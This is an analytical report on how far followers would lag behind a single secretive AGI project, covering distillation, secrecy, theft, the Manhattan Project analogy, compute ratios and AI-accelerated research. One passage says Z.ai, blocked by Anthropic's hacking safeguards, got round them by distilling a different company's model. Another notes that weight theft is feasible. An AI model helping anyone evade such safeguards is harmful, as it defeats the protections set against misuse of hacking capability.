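Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation lets developers get close to the frontier with several times less computing power than the leaders use, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. For example, people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but small models do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

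The amount of data probably doesn't limit distillation. Epoch AI notes that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert guesses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

Lambert still does not think distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a time gap. The best models now learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and trains on its own successes and failures, and another model's attempts cannot replace these. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that distillation gives a model a good start at reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.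 *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that copying a trained model's behaviour works badly on long tasks, because the copy does not learn to recover from mistakes. This would fit AISI's finding that open-weight models were furthest behind on long simulated cyberattacks.

A rough conversion into months is possible. Suppose that effective computing power at the frontier, meaning chips multiplied by improvements in algorithms, grows tenfold a year. A follower that lost a saving of m times would then need 12 × log₁₀(m) months of growth to make it up:

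- 3.6 months for a twofold saving
- 5.7 months for a threefold saving
- 8.4 months for a fivefold saving

Losing distillation could therefore more than double a four-month lag. This is roughly an upper limit, because followers would replace some of the lost data. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor Kevin Xu argues that independent Chinese developers distil because China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay experts to write training data. He thinks such an industry would be easy to build and that ending distillation would be a "temporary setback" for some companies.

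Cyber capabilities provide a partial test of secrecy, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and so leaves little for others to distil. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why K3 matched leading models on general tests but did badly at building exploits. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers first tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the safeguards. They then switched to another American company's leading model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later reached roughly the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Z.ai could not query. So a follower can catch up with a model it cannot access, but Z.ai had help from other strong models that were on sale.

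A single project that sold no access to its models would end distillation from them, leaving followers only older models to copy. If it sold access to countries in good standing, as in the Intelsat plan, some outputs would probably leak. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. To limit copying, the project could check customers' identities or, as the American agencies recommend, subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers.

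### Published research

Developers also learn from the papers, code and models that others publish. Leading companies already keep their most valuable methods secret, so a secretive single project would cut off less of this material than it might seem.

Much of what Chinese developers read comes from one another. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that open sharing lets them innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives an insider's account in which DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap by training it further. An American project could not stop this exchange by keeping its own work secret.

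The project could read the followers' papers without publishing any of its own. Today leaders and followers copy each other's ideas, and Epoch AI doubts that this helps the followers much more than the leaders. With a secretive project, only the project would benefit from copying, so the lag would grow even if the followers worked as fast as before.

### Staff who change employer

People who have built a frontier model know which experiments failed, and published papers rarely include this. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes American companies hiring key staff from each other for their "secret sauce", which spreads knowledge slowly and at high cost.

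Most of this movement already favours the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers go the other way, for example from OpenAI to Mistral.

A single project could limit how much knowledge spreads through staff moves by requiring security clearances and imposing long bans on working for rivals. It could also divide the work so that few people understood all of it. But researchers would still know what they had learned before it started. Followers would probably gain most from staff moves in the project's first year, when researchers left out of it were looking for jobs and their knowledge was still up to date.

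### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would close the lag, but only for the thief. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer in about a day and a half. A well-run project would notice or block such a transfer, but every foreign intelligence service would be focused on that one project.

The clearest public case of theft involves trade secrets, not model weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). One indictment is a poor guide to how much theft contributes, since the most successful thefts may never become known.

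Most excluded countries would gain little from a successful theft. A government that stole the project's weights would probably keep them secret and might use them against the countries that lacked them. The theft would shorten the open-weight lag only if the thief passed the knowledge to developers who publish their weights.

### Knowing that something works

A developer that knows a goal is reachable can commit people and chips to it without fear that the approach is a dead end. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many athletes broke once one person had. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release, although OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked.

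A developer that knows something works still has to experiment. MiniMax and Z.ai used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Even a follower that knew the whole method would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

This channel would be the hardest for a project to close. In April 2026, Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do but withheld the model, and that was enough to show rivals what to aim for. A project could keep its results secret as well, but it would give up some of their value, because using new drugs, weapons or scientific discoveries would reveal that something had worked.

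### How fast the lag could grow

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long a pause in AI development could last, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion grows with the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn. In a simple version, the leader advances by one month of progress each month, and the follower's speed is

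speed = r + k × G,

where r is the follower's own research, G is the lag in months, and k is how quickly the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge. The lag is steady when the speed equals 1, which gives G = (1 − r) / k.

In one of the paper's examples, the follower is six months behind and gets 61% of its progress from diffusion. If the same share applies to a four-month lag, then r = 0.39 and k = 0.61 / 4, or about 0.15. Secrecy that halved k would eventually double the lag to eight months, and secrecy that reduced k to zero would make the lag grow by 0.61 months every month, without limit.

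| Share of progress from diffusion | Lag after 1 year if secrecy halves k | Lag after 1 year if k is zero | Lag after 2 years if k is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4 months | 7.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 61% | 6.4 months | 11.3 months | 18.6 months |
| 90% | 7.0 months | 14.8 months | 25.6 months |

Nobody has measured the real share, but MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending on experiments suggests it is well below 90%. Total secrecy is also unlikely, and followers would still have everything the leaders had revealed before the project began. The lag would therefore probably grow more slowly at first than the last two columns suggest. The table also assumes that the project would advance no faster than today's companies do.

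### Measuring the lag when models stay secret

Published lags leave out the internal frontier, which is always some way ahead because developers finish models before they release them. The true lag is

true lag = published lag + release delay.

Suppose a project finishes a model in January and releases it in September, and an open-weight model matches it the following January. The published lag would be four months, but the open-weight model would have reached that level twelve months after the project did.

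Whether the published lag stayed at four months would depend on how much followers learn from released models. If they learned only from released models, an eight-month delay would hold them back by eight months, so the published lag would still be four months but the true lag would be twelve. If they learned nothing from released models, they would stay four months behind the project's internal models and reach each level four months before the project released anything as good. The published lag would then be minus four months, and open-weight models would seem to have overtaken the frontier even though their true lag had not changed.

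If the project released nothing, nobody outside it could measure the lag. An excluded country would have to guess from indirect signs, such as unexpected discoveries or unusually capable cyberattacks. It would not know whether its fallback was four months or two years behind, so it could not judge how much access to the project was worth.

Some of this has already begun. In September 2026, five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that neither that model nor the newer Mythos 5 was available to the general public.

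So far, leaving out such models has made only a modest difference. On the Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview was three points ahead of GPT-5.5, which became publicly available the same month, though its lead on ExploitBench was larger. Both comparisons were possible because Anthropic announced the model and let government institutes test it. A single project might do neither. It would also be under less pressure to release models quickly. In February, Interconnects argued that no leading developer would soon risk ending sales of API access, which lets other software use its models, but that argument would not apply to a developer without rivals.

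### The Manhattan Project

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. Most American officials had expected a much longer lag. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had suggested it might take up to twenty years. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had come much closer in 1944, when they warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

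Espionage explains part of the surprise. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. By that estimate, the Soviet test would have come in early 1951 without espionage, still more than two years before the date the CIA had considered most probable.

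The Soviet Union also learned through open channels. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, and in August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb, which Soviet publishers soon translated. Secrecy had earlier provided a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Rival governments might draw a similar conclusion if the leading AI companies suddenly stopped releasing models.

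Britain's experience is closer to that of a friendly country outside a single AGI project. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the McMahon Act of August 1946 ended the sharing of American nuclear secrets, even with allies. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one on 3 October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test. Its scientists remembered a lot from Los Alamos, but Britain had to build its own reactors and plutonium plant with far less money than the superpowers had. Four weeks after the British test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, which was about 400 times as powerful. Congress allowed full cooperation again only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

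The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and produce plutonium, which took years. An AI model's weights are the finished product, so theft could shorten the lag much more. Followers in AI would also start much closer to the leader. The Soviet Union had no reactor when the war ended, whereas open-weight developers in 2026 had already trained strong models and were a few months behind. A new project would therefore have fewer secrets to keep from them.

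Nuclear tests were also easier to detect. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, and President Truman announced the test within a month. A new AI model leaves no such trace. And a country that matched the first atomic bomb had a weapon that could destroy a city, even if its rivals had better ones. But matching a four-year-old AI model might be worth very little in cyber conflict or war, because the frontier keeps moving.

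Neither the Soviet Union nor Britain published its bomb design, so the short Soviet lag did not give most other countries a bomb. Excluded countries would be in the same position if the developers that caught up with a single AGI project kept their weights secret.

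## What would far greater resources do to the lag?

Each further tenfold advantage in computing power would probably add a one-time increase of about a year to the lag. The lag would keep growing only if the project's research also ran faster than its followers', most likely because AI was doing more and more of the project's research.

### How Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out only 173 days later and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. The ratio was similar for an earlier pair of models, as Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI trained o1 with ten times as much computation as DeepSeek used for R1.

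Better algorithms account for part of the difference, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this reduction that range from threefold a year for the first stage of training alone to tenfold a year for the whole process. At those rates, 173 days of progress would have cut the computation Moonshot needed by a factor of 1.7 to 3.

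Later chips explain very little. A newer chip does the same operations for less money, so it narrows the gap in cost but not in operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites a finding that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, 173 days of improvement would have saved Moonshot about 15%, and export controls limited which chips it could buy.

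Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score accounts for a factor of about 1.3, assuming that the frontier's recent gain of 14 ECI points a year reflects a tenfold annual rise in effective compute (chips times better algorithms). That leaves a factor of roughly three to five. Imitation could explain that, given Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving from distillation alone. Moonshot's own engineering may also have helped, because a company short of chips has more reason to gamble on methods that save computation.

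The estimates are too uncertain for a precise breakdown. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and its figure for Kimi K2.5 "likely". If OpenAI used half as much computation as Epoch AI estimates, the leftover factor would be between 1.4 and 2.5. If it used twice as much, the factor would be between 6 and 10, which would be hard to explain by imitation. Training compute is also a poor predictor of capability. Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations, 86 times its figure for Kimi K2.5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

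These figures also leave out the experiments that developers run before the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final runs. But the gap in total spending is similar in size. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### Why followers catch up without overtaking

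Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability over time, and a performance effect, in which every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

Suppose one developer spends ten times as much as another, and the same money buys ten times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's level after a year, but by then the larger one is a year further on. Both improve at the same speed, so the lag stays at a year as long as the larger one keeps spending ten times as much.

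The leader's advantage shrinks if the task has a performance ceiling. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer had almost nothing left to gain, and everyone else caught up. But when a small increase in compute suddenly produces a new ability, the richest developer may be the only one with it for a while.

Pilz and colleagues assume that spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better algorithms, and that each can use only the models it trains. But they point out that large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, both of which widen the gap. Open weights narrow it by giving everyone a capability at once. A single project would probably outspend its followers, share little and keep its weights to itself, all of which would widen the gap.

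### Ten or a hundred times the computing power

Extra computing power can be converted into months in the same way as the saving from distillation, but the answer depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a developer with M times as much as its rival is ahead by

lead in months = 12 × log M ÷ log g.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, g is about 10, the figure Davidson and Houlden (2025) use for recent years in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* If algorithms improve tenfold a year, g is 33.

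| Computing power relative to rivals | Lead if g is 10 | Lead if g is 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 30 times | 18 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 16 months |

A project with ten times its rivals' computing power would be in roughly the position of the leading American companies today. According to the table, those companies should be 8 to 12 months ahead of the open-weight developers, but they have been only 4 to 6 months ahead because followers copy from them. If copying kept saving followers the same amount of time, a project with 100 times their computing power would be a further 8 to 12 months ahead, for a total lag of 12 to 18 months.

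Forethought's Intelsat plan is less extreme. Its training runs would be three or ten times the usual size, adding 4 to 12 months to the lag. Merging four equally large companies would give the combined company four times the computing power each had before, adding 5 to 7 months.

The true gain could be larger, because some algorithms help more in bigger training runs. Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A slowdown in the supply of chips or power would also make an advantage last longer. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, followers would need 25 months to close a tenfold gap.

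A richer project could also spend more on running its models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are bigger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. If that price also fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a follower could buy the same performance a year later for $300 to $600. A tenfold larger running budget would therefore be worth a lead of 12 to 17 months, which is close to the estimate for training.

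These leads stay constant as long as the ratio of computing power does. They would grow if the project or its allies stopped followers from getting more chips. Followers could still improve their algorithms threefold a year, but that would give them only about half the progress the leader makes from a tenfold annual rise in effective compute. They would fall about half a month further behind every month, and probably more, since developers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

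### When the leader's research speeds up

The gap between a fast leader and a slower follower is easiest to calculate if progress is counted in months at today's pace. Let L₀ be the lag at the start, m the leader's research speed and f the follower's, where 1 is today's speed. After t months, the gap is

gap = L₀ + (m − f) × t.

Suppose the lag starts at 4 months and the leader's research runs three times as fast as today. If the follower's speed doesn't change, the lag after a year is 4 + (3 − 1) × 12 = 28 months. If the follower speeds up to 2.5 times today's speed, the lag is 10 months.

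The calendar lag would be shorter than this, because the leader would have made those months of progress at triple speed. The time since the leader was at the follower's level is the gap divided by m.

| Follower's speed (f) | Gap after a year, in months of progress at today's pace | Lag on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 9.3 months |
| 2 | 16 | 5.3 months |
| 2.5 | 10 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 months |

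With the follower at 2.5, the published lag would fall from 4 months to 3.3 while the capability gap more than doubled. A government that watched only the published lag would think its fallback was improving. With the follower at 1, the gap would be about 33 ECI points, roughly the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three years later.

### How much AI sped up research in 2026

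The best evidence on m comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

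*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The result depends heavily on the analysis, with the estimate ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices and falling to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

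Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If that is right, a company that has learned how to automate research has knowledge worth hiding from the developers behind it, and a single project would have even more reason to hide it.

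Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because computing power also drives progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas too, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she puts the increase at around tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelvefold.

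Employees may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but other figures also suggest a benefit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure may overstate the gain, because AI may write longer code than people do for the same result, and some of the extra code may be barely useful.

The open-weight developers must have sped up too, or the lag would have grown. If the frontier has moved at 1.9 times its old pace since October 2025 and the lag has stayed at about four calendar months, the gap would have grown to 7.6 months of progress at the old pace, and followers would have been moving at about 1.6 times their old speed. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, followers would have been moving at about 1.3 times their old speed. They sped up partly by learning from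 the leaders' models, which a single project might no longer sell.

### Could AI research accelerate itself?

AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which could speed up research further. Davidson and Houlden simulate this loop, starting when AI can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. They assume the company's computing power does not grow, so all further progress comes from better software.

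In their model, progress jumps when the AI researchers start work. It then accelerates or slows according to a number called r, the returns to software research. If each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software quality, r is above 1 and progress accelerates. The time that software takes to double changes at each step according to

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)),

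where p is smaller when researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. If p is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer.

Davidson and Houlden estimate r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They expect software to improve about eight times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024 once the AI researchers start, though it could be anywhere from 2 to 32 times. They see a 60% chance that at least three years of progress will fit into one year, and a 20% chance that ten will. An m of 3 is therefore near the middle of their forecast. If m were 10 and followers continued at today's speed, the gap would reach more than nine years of progress within a year. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

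The scenario *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, projects faster progress. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, it fits about ten years of progress into 13 months. They give a 20% chance to anything faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as several months ahead of that scenario. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, but this depends on the acceleration compounding, which is the disputed point.

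Experience in other industries suggests it might not compound. Cunningham and colleagues note that ideas in fields from farming to chipmaking have become harder to find, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI research could be an exception, because each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce.

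Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this feedback was already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They calculated that it would be if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9%. The frontier gains 14 points a year, which would make research seven times as productive at 15% a point and about three times as productive at 9%. The gain per point has been rising, and the estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), describe the calculation as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

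### Bottlenecks and who they would hurt

Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra research labour can replace computing power. In one version of its model, labour substitutes well for chips, so thousands of AI researchers could make up for a shortage. In another version, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more chips. The data were too limited to show which version is right. Davidson and Houlden's model falls between the two, and if the second is right, their forecast is much too fast.

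Progress could also speed up briefly and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but make little progress on the rest. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. In that case, an excluded country's hospitals and factories would lose less than the gap suggested.

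A bottleneck would slow the leader, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the lag. If experiments limit progress, the developer with the most chips can run the most experiments. Followers with a tenth as many chips would reach the limit sooner, so AI researchers would help them less. Diminishing returns are better for followers, because the leader has to find ever harder ideas while followers can rediscover known ones. If r stays below 1, a fixed advantage in resources should therefore produce a fairly steady lag. If r is above 1, a small early lead could grow very large.

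### Would a monopoly be slower?

Davidson and Houlden's scenario has no pauses to make sure that AI is safe or to help people understand what it is doing, but a single project would be free to pause. If it did, it would progress more slowly than the forecasts suggest, and Pilz and colleagues note that followers could narrow the gap if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities.

Competition also seems to have kept the leaders moving. Frontier releases came 51 days apart in the agent era, compared with 213 days before reasoning models, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic waited at most about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for 218 days after it finished training. These figures are weaker evidence about the pace of research than about the pace of releases, since a company can keep improving its models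 while it delays a release. A monopoly might release products more slowly but still hurry its research, especially if it feared a rival state.

Merging companies would also let the project stop duplicating experiments that rivals now run separately. But four times as many researchers in one organisation would not produce four times as many ideas, and security rules that kept teams apart would reduce their output further. A single management could also back the wrong approach, with nobody outside the project to prove it wrong. xAI's experience with Grok 4 suggests that a developer can use a huge amount of computing power and still get an ordinary frontier model.

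Followers would also have AI systems doing research. Suppose that the help AI gives to research doubles with each year of progress. A follower whose models were four months behind would get 2^(−4/12), or 79%, as much help as the leader, so if the leader moved at 3, the follower would move at about 2.4. For a well-equipped follower, the example's 10-month gap is therefore more plausible than the 28-month one. Ten months is probably optimistic for most followers, though, because they would need enough chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader, and their share of the help would fall as the gap grew.

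If the project slowed down instead, its followers would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that is four months behind and gets 61% of its progress from the leader would need about six months, rather than four, to catch up with a project that stopped completely. A Western project would have to fit any pause into that time unless China agreed to pause as well. A project that included China and enforced a ban on training elsewhere could pause for much longer, because its followers would make almost no progress.
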